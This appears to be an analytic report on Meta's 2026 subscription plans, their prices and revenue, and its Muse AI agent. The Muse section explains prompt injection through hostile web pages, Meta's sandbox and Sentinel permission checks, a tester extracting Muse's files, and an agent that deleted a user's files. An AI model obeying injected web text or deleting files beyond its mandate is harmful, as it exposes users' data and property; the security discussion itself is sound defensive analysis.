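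Better placement in search raises the same kind of problem as Story Spotlight. A bakery that pays for Advanced may appear above one that doesn't, and the second bakery may feel it has to subscribe too. If both pay, neither gains an advantage over the other, but Meta receives $49.99 a month from each. Advanced also offers subscribers a chance to appear in Facebook users' feeds, which businesses have usually bought through advertising. Meta does not intend its paid benefits for governments, political organizations or politicians.

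Essential closely resembles Meta Verified. Both include a verified badge and monitoring for impostor accounts, and Essential's $14.99 price is what Meta Verified originally cost through an app store. But Meta Verified covered each platform separately, as UploadVR explained, whereas Essential's badge works on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp Business. Meta added the three Plus plans and the extra AI use to Essential after testing began.

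The newer plan may offer less human support than Meta Verified, which included it for account problems. Meta lists chats with a human agent only for Advanced and higher plans, and Advanced includes one a month. Essential subscribers may still have some basic help, since Meta calls these chats "additional support".

Meta said in May that Meta Verified would remain available "for now". Essential looks like its replacement, given Gleit's plan to bring all subscriptions together, but Meta has not announced an end date. Core and Premium do not include the badge. Essential includes both the badge and the Plus features for $5 less than Premium, but only for accounts that qualify for a creator or business plan.

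### Prices abroad and availability in December 2026

Meta charges less for the Plus plans in some countries. In India, Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus each cost 99 rupees (about $1) and WhatsApp Plus costs 79 rupees, according to Kanchwala's *Meta One Subscription Bundle For Facebook, Instagram & WhatsApp Launched In India*.

In the United Arab Emirates, the discount from US prices depends on the product. The News International's *Meta launches new subscription with enhanced AI features and premium tools* (2026) lists WhatsApp Plus at 5.99 dirhams and the other two at 7.99 each, about 55 percent of the US prices. Core costs 22.9 dirhams, or 78 percent of the US price. Premium costs 76.99 dirhams, about $21, slightly more than in the United States.

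The discount shrinks as the share of AI in the plan grows. This makes sense if Meta sets prices partly by cost, because a new app icon costs almost nothing to provide anywhere, while generating a video takes the same computing power in Dubai as in Chicago. Local taxes may explain some of the difference. The top business plan fits the pattern less well, since at 1,199 dirhams, or about $326, it costs a third less than in the United States.

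If these prices are correct, people in the Emirates who do not want AI would pay less by buying the three Plus plans separately. Together, those plans cost 21.97 dirhams, almost one dirham less than Core. Meta nonetheless describes Core in general terms as cheaper than subscribing to each app.

By early December, nearly three months after announcing the worldwide launch, Meta still described Meta One as "in limited testing" and not available everywhere. It also wrote that the plans were "becoming available globally", which is probably more accurate. The plans a person can buy depend on their country and account type. Core subscribers must be adults with a personal account, because business accounts have their own plans.

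In September, Meta said that Meta One would soon include Edits, its video-editing app, and by late November the four business plans came with cloud storage for Edits projects. Meta was still working on a way to subscribe on the web around that time. On December 4 it listed the web as an option for Core, but still said billing went through Apple's or Google's app store.

To use a bundle in every app, subscribers have to link their profiles in Accounts Center, where Meta manages a person's accounts together. People who kept WhatsApp separate from Facebook and Instagram therefore have a new reason to connect them. WhatsApp's privacy policy still covers use of the app, but Meta's policy covers subscription details such as payment information and renewal dates.

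## Muse, the paid agent Meta launched in September 2026

On September 8, 2026, a week before it launched Meta One, Meta launched an AI agent called Muse in the United States. Adults could use it for free, or pay $20 or $100 a month to use it more. In January Meta had planned to bring an agent to its users with the help of Manus. By September Manus was independent again, and Muse ran on a model Meta had made itself.

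A month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had described his goal in an essay about what he called personal superintelligence. Fortune (2026) noted how domestic his examples were. Other AI companies were selling agents for office work, but Zuckerberg wrote about one that monitored his sleep, watched him exercise and planned recipes for him to bake with his daughter.

### What Muse does

Using Muse looks much like texting another person. People can message it in its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that they can name it, give it an avatar and choose how it communicates. It can send emails, fill out forms, book travel and buy things. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) also suggests using it to get a better price for a car, lower a bill, or turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. According to tbreak, it can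 also produce documents, web pages and interactive dashboards.

Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, and contacts the user when something changes or it needs permission. It also remembers details from earlier conversations and makes suggestions without being asked. For example, it is supposed to recall which friends don't eat meat before it sends invitations to a dinner party.

To do all this, Muse needs access to much of a user's personal information. Users can connect it to Gmail, Outlook, Google Calendar, Spotify, Instagram and Facebook. SiliconANGLE reports that it also connects to financial, health and smart-home apps. If Meta has not built a connection to a service, Muse can write its own, as long as the service offers a way for other software to use it.

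Some businesses do not want customers to use agents. Axios reported that the restaurant booking service Resy has made clear it will delete the accounts of people who do.

### Free use and the paid plans

The $20 plan is called Power and the $100 plan is called Maximum, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026). Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, told Axios that "the vast majority of users" should be able to do what they needed for free, and that the subscriptions helped cover the computing costs of the heaviest users.

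SiliconANGLE reported that the free allowance is up to 100 million tokens a week. The 50-step task used earlier to estimate the costs of Manus needs about 1.5 million tokens, so the allowance would cover about 67 such tasks a week if Meta counts every token the model reads or writes. At the 2025 price of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, with caching, those tasks would cost about $54 a week, or $235 a month, which is more than twice the price of the Maximum plan.

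Meta's own costs are probably much lower, because it runs its own model on its own servers and doesn't pay another company's profit margin. It must also expect most people to use only a small part of the allowance. Someone who asks Muse to book a restaurant on Friday and move a dentist's appointment on Monday would use very little of it.

The limits of the paid plans are less clear. Meta's launch announcement says only that they are for "people who want to do more". In late September, XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) still listed the limits at each price among the details that Meta might publish later. The app has a usage meter, but someone choosing between Power and Maximum cannot easily tell what the extra $80 buys. According to tbreak, new users must enter a payment card even for the free version, because heavy use can move them onto a paid plan.

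Meta sells Muse separately from Meta One. The Meta One benefits Meta listed in the autumn do not include the agent, and the company's August rules, which predate Muse, applied the AI allowance to Meta AI, Facebook, Messenger and Instagram. Someone who wants both Meta One Premium and Muse Power would therefore pay $39.99 a month in total.

Keeping Muse separate from the Core subscription makes commercial sense. Giving a Core subscriber a few more videos costs Meta very little, but running an agent in the background all day could cost the whole $7.99 fee. Meta could still combine the subscriptions once it knows how much people use Muse.

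### How Muse would book a trip

Suppose a user asks Muse to book a ski weekend in the French Alps with two friends, an example from Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026), which announced the agent's launch in the European Union. The steps below follow Meta's published design.

The message travels over a secure connection to the user's own virtual machine, a section of a Meta server that behaves like a separate computer. Each machine has a browser, stores files and can run programs. XenoSpectrum reported that outside observers had found two virtual processors, about 8 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of storage, which is roughly comparable to a modest laptop. Meta does not guarantee those figures. They don't affect how capable the AI is, because Muse Spark, the model that makes the decisions, runs on other Meta servers.

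Like Manus, Muse works in a loop, taking one action at a time. It might begin, for example, by looking for a free weekend in the user's calendar. Users can let Muse read their calendar but not change it, and they can choose whether it may only read their email or also send messages. They can limit some permissions to one task or a set period.

Next, Muse looks for trains and hotels in its browser, where it is most exposed to attack. A web page can contain text written to mislead an agent, such as an instruction to forward the user's emails to a stranger. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the web page as the same kind of text. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), by a vice president at Meta, explains that the company trained the model to recognize such attempts but assumed that some would succeed.

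Meta therefore divided the virtual machine in two. Muse and the programs it runs are in a closed-off part, where even full administrator rights give no control over the rest of the machine. The other part holds passwords and several safety services. One of these services uses separate AI models to inspect Muse Spark's inputs and outputs.

Another service, called Sentinel, checks everything Muse tries to send to the internet against the permissions the user has given. It can allow an action, block it or ask the user. If a hotel's website did cause Muse to try to forward private emails, Sentinel should stop the message or show it to the user first, and Muse cannot override it.

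To book the train, Muse may need to log in to the user's account with the railway. The password is in secure storage, and Muse can use it but not read it, even if the user typed it into Muse's browser. A successful prompt injection should therefore not be able to reveal the password.

Muse then asks for approval to pay. It can use Link, a payment service from Stripe that creates a single-use card number, so neither Muse nor the hotel sees the user's real card. Muse asks again before it emails the plans to the two friends. Afterward the user can review a record of everything it did.

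These protections deal mainly with theft and actions the user has not authorized. They help much less if Muse books the right hotel for the wrong weekend, because the payment would be permitted and the business legitimate. Only the user could catch that mistake, by reading the request before approving it. Link's purchase protections cover things such as lost or damaged goods and free returns on eligible purchases, but they may not cover a nonrefundable hotel room.

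More requests for approval would not necessarily help. Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small step start approving without reading. Muse is designed to carry out low-risk tasks the user has already authorized and to interrupt only for sensitive ones. That seems sensible, but much depends on which actions Meta considers sensitive.

### What critics and testers found

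Meta had reason to be careful with Muse. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, wrote in a widely shared post that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had deleted files from her computer after she gave it access to her email. Sheasha wrote that Meta's staff had let Muse run unattended with their inboxes and calendars, and that this "didn't always work out as planned". He expected Muse to keep making mistakes, though fewer and less damaging ones.

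Critics doubted that the public would accept this. Forkast described Muse as "still prone to 'firefighting'" and attributed that view to Meta. It also cited a figure that 75 percent of users were uncomfortable letting agents handle their money. Such figures are a poor forecast of behavior because they reflect what people say about a product few of them have tried. Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online* pointed out that a misunderstanding costs more once an agent can spend money.

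In *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem*, James (2026) described a test in which he asked Muse for the files in his own session's environment and received a copy.

Meta has generally responded to security concerns by publishing the design and paying people who find faults in it. It ran a private reward program before the launch and opened it to everyone on September 8. The program pays up to $300,000 for a valid report, and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. The amounts suggest that Meta considers such attacks possible and serious.

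Neither the design nor the rewards show how often Muse gets an ordinary task right, and Meta's launch announcement gives no success rate. For someone deciding whether to pay $20 a month, reliability is at least as important as security. An agent that booked one trip in ten incorrectly would need so much checking that many people would rather book trips themselves.

### The promise to keep conversations out of advertising

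Muse contains no ads, and Meta promises to keep people's conversations with it, and the contents of their virtual machines, out of its advertising systems. By contrast, Meta has used conversations with Meta AI to help choose ads in most countries since December 2025.

The promise costs Meta advertising revenue, because a request to plan a ski weekend reveals when someone will travel, where they are going and how much they will spend, and advertisers would pay well to know that. But people who suspected Meta of using their emails to sell ads would probably not connect their email at all, which would make Muse of little use to them. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Meta wants its new AI agent to run your digital life*, Meta first had to win people's trust.

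In *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, Constantin (2026) called the security design more considered than the usual launch assurances. But she pointed out that the promise about advertising was for now "a policy rather than a property of the system". The virtual machines protect users from one another and from hostile websites, but not from Meta, which owns the servers and writes the software. Meta could change its policy, or an employee or a faulty program could break it, and users would have no technical way to notice.

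Meta has said it will close this gap with a version called Muse Confidential VM. It would encrypt the entire virtual machine (VM), including the user's conversations, with a key that only the user has, so Meta could not read the contents. Moxie Marlinspike, who co-founded the messaging service Signal and helped design WhatsApp's encryption, advised Meta on separating users' data, according to Social Media Today.

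The confidential version is harder to build than an encrypted messaging service. WhatsApp can deliver a message without reading it, but Muse Spark has to process the text of a request to act on it, and it does so on servers outside the user's virtual machine. Those servers could expose the conversation even if the user's files were encrypted, so Meta would have to protect the servers too, and outside experts would need a way to check that it had.

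In September Meta promised the confidential version for "later this year", but there was no sign of it by December 7, when Muse became available in the European Union. Until it is released, users have to rely on Meta's assurances.

Meta's promise has some legal force because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that break their public promises about privacy. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the FTC's accusation that it had violated an earlier privacy order. Meta therefore has a strong reason to keep this promise, but the 2019 case, part of the history that tbreak raised, is also a reason to doubt that it will.

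The launch announcement also does not cover purchases that Meta learns about from shops. Many online shops use Meta's tracking tools, which send Meta a record of purchases. If Muse buys ski gloves from such a shop, Meta might learn of the purchase this way and use it for advertising without taking anything from the virtual machine.

Meta can use people's conversations with Muse to train its AI models unless they object, even if the data is kept away from its ad systems. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026) explains that the training setting is on by default, and that turning it off also excludes earlier conversations from future training. Meta says it never trains on interactions that contain private messages, such as emails or Instagram direct messages.

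Wang told Axios that Meta was considering ways to earn money from shopping through Muse. If hotels paid Meta a commission on bookings, Meta would profit when Muse recommended the hotels that paid most, even if no user's data reached an advertiser. Meta has not announced such an arrangement.

### Did Muse replace Manus?

Before the launch, the press called Muse by its internal name, Hatch. *Meta Plans Personalized Agentic AI Assistants for Users* summarizes two reports on the project. The Financial Times wrote that some Meta employees were testing an assistant based on Muse Spark and that the company wanted something similar to OpenClaw. The Information reported that OpenClaw inspired Hatch and that Meta aimed to finish internal testing by the end of June. Sheasha later confirmed that Hatch is the name Meta's engineers use for Muse in its code.

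He also wrote that Meta employees had been working on Muse and using it since early 2026. If that means before late April, when China ordered Meta to give up Manus, the order did not prompt the project. Meta might still have wanted an alternative in case the Chinese review, which began in January, went badly. Or it may have wanted its own agent alongside the one it had bought.

Meta owned Manus while developing Muse, and former Manus employees were working in Meta's Singapore office by April. They could have contributed to Muse, but there is no public evidence that they did. The launch announcement does not mention Manus, and both press reports named a different agent as the model for Hatch.

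The similarities between the two products do not settle the question either. Both give a language model a browser, files and a virtual computer, but so do many other agents. Ji Yichao, the chief scientist of Manus, published several of his team's methods in 2025, so any engineer at Meta could have read them. Shared code, or an account from somebody who worked on both products, would be better evidence.

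The products are also meant for somewhat different work:

| | Manus, around the end of 2025 | Muse, at its launch |
|---|---|---|
| Typical tasks | Research reports, charts, websites | Email, travel, shopping, long-term goals |
| Model | Mainly Claude, from Anthropic | Muse Spark, from Meta |
| Computer | A virtual computer started for a task | One virtual machine assigned to each user |
| Paid plans | From $20 a month | $20 and $100 a month |
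| Measure of use | Credits, based on tokens, computer time and outside data | Tokens, with up to 100 million a week free |

Manus customers typically wanted a finished piece of work, such as a market report. Muse can produce documents too, but Meta presents it mainly as a way to get errands done, and much of its value comes from what it learns about the user over months. Zuckerberg had argued in January that an agent becomes more useful with access to people's history and relationships, and Muse fits that argument more closely than Manus did.

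People can also probably do several times as much work in a month with Muse for free as they could with the $20 Manus membership. That membership came with 4,000 credits, enough for 20 charts like the one in Manus's own examples, or four web apps. Manus had to buy most of its model use from Anthropic and rely on customers' payments, while Meta could fund a free agent with its advertising profits.

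Muse has taken the place that Manus had in Meta's plans for consumers, but not obviously in its plans for businesses. Meta had intended to sell the Manus subscription to many more companies and build the agent into its advertising software, whereas it launched Muse for individual adults. Manus is still on sale, so its customers did not need a replacement. Meta and Manus now compete for some of the same people.

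### Ten million accounts and the launch in Europe

Muse was available in Canada by September 18, and tbreak also listed it as available in Mexico. In October, Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to the Reuters report *Meta's AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings*, published by Global News. That is roughly one in 30 adults in the two countries.

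The number is impressive for a product that asks for a payment card at the start, but it includes everyone who set up an account, even those who gave Muse one task and never returned. Meta could also promote Muse to its apps' enormous existing audience. How regularly people use Muse and how much of their lives they let it manage would be better measures of trust.

Six days before the launch, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, a new version of the agent's underlying model with improvements in programming and the multistep work that agents do. Wang called it "very competitive with frontier models" and said the improvements would help with personal agents (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). At its Connect event, Meta also announced Muse Realtime Avatar, a model that lets people talk to the agent over live video and customize its voice.

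It is unclear which version of Muse Spark the agent uses now. GeekRadar noted that Meta's European announcement names the model without a version number. Subscribers may therefore notice Muse getting better or worse at a task without knowing whether the model has changed.

Muse launched in the United Kingdom in November. Clifton (2026), in *Meta's AI agent Muse launches in the UK*, called it the first agent from a large technology company to be released there and expected regulators to watch it closely.

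On December 7 Meta launched Muse in the European Union, for adults on phones and the web. It again offered a free version and paid plans, but its announcement did not list prices for individual countries or name the European companies whose services would work directly with Muse. Muse may still be able to use other companies' websites through its browser.

A European Commission spokesperson confirmed on November 30 that Meta had told the Commission about the launch in advance. *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* (Vegvari, 2026) reports that the Commission has not designated Muse as a core platform service under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the largest digital platforms. The law's special duties therefore do not apply to Muse itself, but they do apply to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and they restrict how Meta may combine personal data from those apps with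 data from its other services. A European who connects Muse to Instagram is asking Meta to combine some of that data, so the Commission may still take an interest in how Meta asks for permission.

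## What the subscriptions earn and who pays for them

Meta had reached 15 million subscriptions and trials by the time it launched Meta One in September 2026, according to *Meta's subscription push lifts Instagram in-app purchase revenue 475 percent* (Rojas, 2026). Meta did not say how many of these were free trials or how many belonged to each plan. It is also unclear whether the total includes Meta Verified, the older paid badge.

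If all 15 million were separate, paying people, they would be about 0.4 percent of the 3.64 billion who use a Meta app each day, half the rate at X and far below Snapchat's 3 percent. But Snapchat has sold subscriptions for four years, while Meta's Plus plans had been on sale worldwide for less than four months.

### Revenue from subscriptions

Meta presumably counts revenue from the new plans in the apps' "other" line, along with WhatsApp paid messaging and Meta Verified. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from Meta (2026). *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) gives the apps' total revenue for the third quarter as $64.158 billion. Subtracting advertising leaves about $1.1 billion.

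| Quarter | Advertising ($ billion) | "Other" app revenue ($ billion) | "Other" as a share of Meta's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 50.08 | 0.69 | 1.3% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 58.1 | 0.80 | 1.3% |
| First, 2026 | 55.02 | 0.88 | 1.6% |
| Second, 2026 | 59.36 | 1.01 | 1.7% |
| Third, 2026 | 63.06 | 1.10 | 1.7% |

"Other" revenue grew 73 percent year on year in both the first and second quarters of 2026, but only 59 percent in the third, the first full quarter of Plus sales. The launch had no obvious effect on growth. Free trials and low prices in countries such as India would have limited revenue at first, and the quarter included only about two weeks of Meta One.

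WhatsApp paid messaging was bringing in roughly $500 million a quarter at the end of 2025. Even if it had not grown since, everything else would account for only about $600 million of the third-quarter figure. Meta's old and new subscriptions together therefore probably supplied less than 1 percent of its revenue.

When Meta launched the Plus plans in May, a figure of $1 billion circulated as the annual run rate of its subscriptions. Meta's July results do not include that figure, but they help show what revenue it could have covered. It equals $250 million a quarter, which is less than the roughly $380 million of first-quarter "other" revenue that did not come from paid messaging.

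Instagram Plus can have contributed very little of the $1 billion, because Meta had tested it in only a few countries, for about $1 to $2 a month. Even at $2.15 a month, the price in Mexico, it would have needed nearly 39 million subscribers to reach a run rate of $1 billion. Most of the money must have come from older products, especially Meta Verified, so the figure is a poor measure of demand for the new plans.

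### What people spend in the apps

Two research firms, Appfigures and Apptopia, estimate how much people spend through app stores. Rojas reports that in the week of September 9, Instagram took in an average of $1.2 million a day, up from $209,000 a day over the previous eight weeks. Facebook's daily average rose 143 percent to $528,000. The combined increase was about $1.3 million a day, which would come to $475 million over a full year. Meta earns $1.3 million from advertising in less than three minutes.

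Rojas credits Meta One with the increase, but it began around September 9, before Meta One launched on September 15. The single-app plans may have become available to more people that week, or Meta may have promoted them more heavily. The estimates also leave out WhatsApp and web purchases, and they can include other in-app purchases, such as Meta Verified. One week is too short to show how many subscribers will stay.

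After the increase, Americans accounted for 32 percent of spending on Instagram and 39 percent on Facebook, about 10 percent above their usual share. Rojas infers from this that Americans subscribe at a higher rate than people elsewhere. One American subscriber to Instagram Plus also brings in as much revenue as four in India, so these shares of spending do not show where most subscribers live.

### What people said they would pay for

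The research firm Forrester (2026) polled 455 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada on January 27 and 28, just after Meta's plan became public. All of them used Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp at least weekly. They belonged to an online research community, and Forrester did not weight the answers to represent the three countries' populations.

About 15 percent said they would likely subscribe, and 70 percent said they "definitely" or "probably" wouldn't. Many of those who wouldn't subscribe had used the apps for free for years and saw no reason to start paying. Others mentioned the cost of living, having too many subscriptions already, or a dislike of AI. Some objected on principle to giving Meta money.

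Forrester also asked people which of eight possible features they would find most valuable, allowing up to three choices. Forty-seven percent chose none. "Audience and privacy controls" came first with 27 percent, followed by anonymous Story viewing and expanded AI creation tools with 19 percent each. Priority access to new features and support got 18 percent, analytics 15 percent and help from an AI agent 10 percent. A list of followers who do not follow back got 9 percent and unlimited audience lists 8 percent.

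Audience lists came last, even though the broad category they belong to, control over who sees a post, came first. People may like the idea of more privacy without wanting this particular tool. Meta later included audience lists in Instagram Plus anyway, along with a form of anonymous viewing.

About 68 of the 455 people polled, or 15 percent, were likely subscribers. Of these, 39 percent would pay up to $3.99 a month, 26 percent would pay $4 to $7.99, and the rest would pay more. Roughly 27 people therefore chose the lowest price range, which is too few to base a price on. Forrester itself warned that what people say in a survey does not translate into what they buy, and nobody in the poll knew the real prices or the final list of features.

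EMARKETER's *Meta AI's paid tiers test whether ubiquity can translate into adoption* reports a later survey on the AI part of the offer, in which nine in ten US internet users had heard of Meta AI but only 28.3 percent had tried it. The article's summary does not give the sample size or the wording of the survey question. The wording matters because someone who has typed a question into Instagram's search bar may have used Meta AI without knowing its name.

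Mark Zuckerberg's claim of more than a billion monthly users is consistent with the survey, since he was counting people worldwide. But if most Americans have never knowingly tried the free assistant, few will pay for more of it. Meta can still sell them Story tools and custom fonts, which may be one reason it bundled those features with AI.

### Legal charges and AI costs

In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's revenue rose 26 percent to $64.6 billion, while its costs rose 68 percent to $51.6 billion (Meta, 2026). Its operating margin, the share of revenue left after these costs, fell from 40 percent to 20 percent.

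A legal settlement caused most of that fall. In August, Meta settled claims by US states that its apps had harmed teenagers' mental health, and it recorded a charge of $9.89 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Without the charge, costs would have risen 36 percent and the margin would have been about 35 percent. The settlement accounts for about 15 of the 20 percentage points, and other costs account for the rest.

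Meta does not publish a total for its AI costs. In January, it expected infrastructure to account for most of the year's growth in expenses, followed by pay for technical staff, particularly in AI. The second-quarter accounts fit that forecast. Research and development costs rose to $21.7 billion from $12.9 billion a year earlier, and depreciation to $6.4 billion from $4.3 billion. Because depreciation spreads a server's cost over the years Meta uses it, much of what the company buys now will reduce its profits later.

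Meta spent $34.9 billion on servers, data centers and other capital projects in the third quarter, compared with $19.4 billion a year earlier. Its operations brought in $32.8 billion in cash, which left it $2.1 billion short. Its settlement with the states had little to do with this shortfall. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta will pay them about $18 billion over the next decade, with the total depending partly on whether TikTok and YouTube cooperate.

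In October, Meta planned capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026, roughly twice the 2025 figure. It had spent about $86 billion by the end of September, which leaves $49 billion to $59 billion of the planned spending for the last three months of the year.

Meta also raised its forecast for total 2026 expenses from $165–169 billion to $175–179 billion. The increase almost exactly matches the settlement charge, so it is not evidence that AI had become more expensive than Meta expected in July.

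Further legal costs could exceed any subscription revenue. On the day Meta reported its results, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained Facebook users' data. Meta plans to appeal. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reports that Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, warned of further legal risks, including more trials about young people.

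### How much subscriptions could bring in

This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. If 175 million people, about 5 percent of Meta's users, paid $3.99 a month, gross revenue would be 175 million × $3.99 × 12, or about $8.4 billion a year.

App stores would take part of that. Apple's standard commission on new subscriptions has long been 30 percent, which would leave Meta $2.79 of each $3.99. Meta's cost for AI use is unknown, but if it were $1 per subscriber each month, Meta would have $1.79 left.

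| Subscribers | Share of users | Gross revenue a year | After 30% commission | After $1 a month for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 0.4% | $0.7 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 35 million | 1% | $1.7 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 105 million | 3% (Snapchat's rate) | $5.0 billion | $3.5 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 175 million | 5% | $8.4 billion | $5.9 billion | $3.8 billion |

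The 15 million in the first row is the number of subscriptions and trials Meta reported in September. Snapchat's 3 percent is a share of its monthly users, but Meta publishes only a daily user count for all its apps combined. Snapchat's rate would be higher as a share of daily users.

Meta's $3.99 plans include no extra AI, so the last column does not apply to them. It applies better to a plan like Core, though Core costs $7.99 and would leave Meta more to spend on computing. Meta also avoids the app-store commission when people subscribe on the web, where it offers that option.

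Meta's profit depends heavily on the prices it charges abroad. If the average price were $2 a month instead of $4, Meta would keep $1.40 after the commission and only $0.40 after paying for AI. With 175 million subscribers, it would have about $0.8 billion left a year instead of $3.8 billion. Profit would fall by more than three-quarters because the computing would cost the same. Meta therefore has good reason to leave AI out of its cheapest plans.

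### Can subscriptions help pay for AI?

Some analysts expect subscriptions to earn Meta much more than they do now. According to Rojas, two banks have made forecasts: BNP Paribas expects subscriptions to add $13.5 billion in revenue by 2028, and Truist estimates $20 billion by 2030. Earning $13.5 billion a year would require about 282 million subscribers at $3.99 a month, or nearly 8 percent of Meta's daily users, but 56 million at $19.99, the price of Premium. The forecasts therefore depend on Meta persuading many people to buy the more expensive plans, or on large sales to businesses.

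The agent Muse has its own $20 and $100 plans. Zuckerberg told investors in October that Meta aimed to make Muse use computing ten times more efficiently within a year, and that it could become highly profitable within several years (东方财富网, *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会*, 2026). At the 2025 Claude prices used earlier, a full free allowance of Muse would cost $235 a month. A tenfold improvement would cut that to $23.50, still more than the $20 plan brings in. Meta's own costs are probably lower, so the goal may be realistic. But Muse's 10 million accounts include free users, and Meta has not said how many pay.

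The limits on free use also help Meta even if most people who reach them never subscribe, because it can use the freed servers for something more profitable, such as choosing which ads to show.

However, subscriptions are far too small to pay for the whole investment. The $3.8 billion left in the table's most optimistic case would cover about ten days of Meta's 2026 capital spending. Meta expects to save a similar amount by reducing losses at Reality Labs, its headset and glasses business, from $18–19 billion in 2026 to about $15 billion in 2027.

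Meta took on $24.9 billion in new long-term debt in the second quarter, more than Truist expects from subscriptions in all of 2030. It also plans to create a new class of shares without voting rights in January 2027, partly to fund investment.

Advertising is the most likely source of a return on Meta's AI spending. Ad revenue in the third quarter was $13 billion higher than a year earlier, almost as much as BNP Paribas expects subscriptions to add by 2028. Better AI probably contributed to that growth, but it is harder to tell whether the growth justifies the expense. Melissa Otto of S&P Global wrote before the October results that investors still wanted to know how the spending would benefit them.

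### Could charging users reduce advertising revenue?

Subscribers still see ads, so the main danger to advertising revenue is that paid features might make the apps less attractive to other people. In the third quarter, Meta earned an average of $5.77 a month in advertising for each daily user. Two Instagram Plus subscriptions bring in $5.59 after a 30 percent commission, so they would not quite replace the advertising revenue lost if one average user left because of the paid features.

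The most active users are worth more to Meta than the average user because they see more ads and their posts give other people a reason to open the app. If someone who posts Stories every day stopped posting them because subscribers could watch without appearing on the viewer list, Meta would also lose some of the ads it shows that person's friends between Stories.

At the third-quarter rate, Meta would earn about $252 billion a year from advertising. A 2.3 percent fall in that revenue would cancel out the $5.9 billion that 175 million subscribers would bring in after commissions. With 15 million subscribers, a 0.2 percent fall would be enough.

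Paid plans could also increase advertising revenue. Stories that last 48 hours give people more to watch, and someone who pays for Instagram Plus may open the app more often to use the extra features. The business plans could raise or lower ad revenue, because a shop that pays for better placement might spend less on ads, or it might do well enough on Instagram to buy more.

Meta's accounts do not yet show that subscriptions have affected its advertising. Meta (2026) reported that the number of ads it displayed grew 19 percent year on year in the first quarter of 2026. Growth then slowed to 14 percent in the second quarter and 10 percent in the third, but much of this slowdown came before the Plus plans had been on sale for long, and Meta had too few subscribers to explain it. Higher prices offset only part of the slowdown. The average price per ad rose 12 percent in the first quarter and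 14 percent in the third, while growth in advertising revenue slowed from 33 percent to 26 percent.
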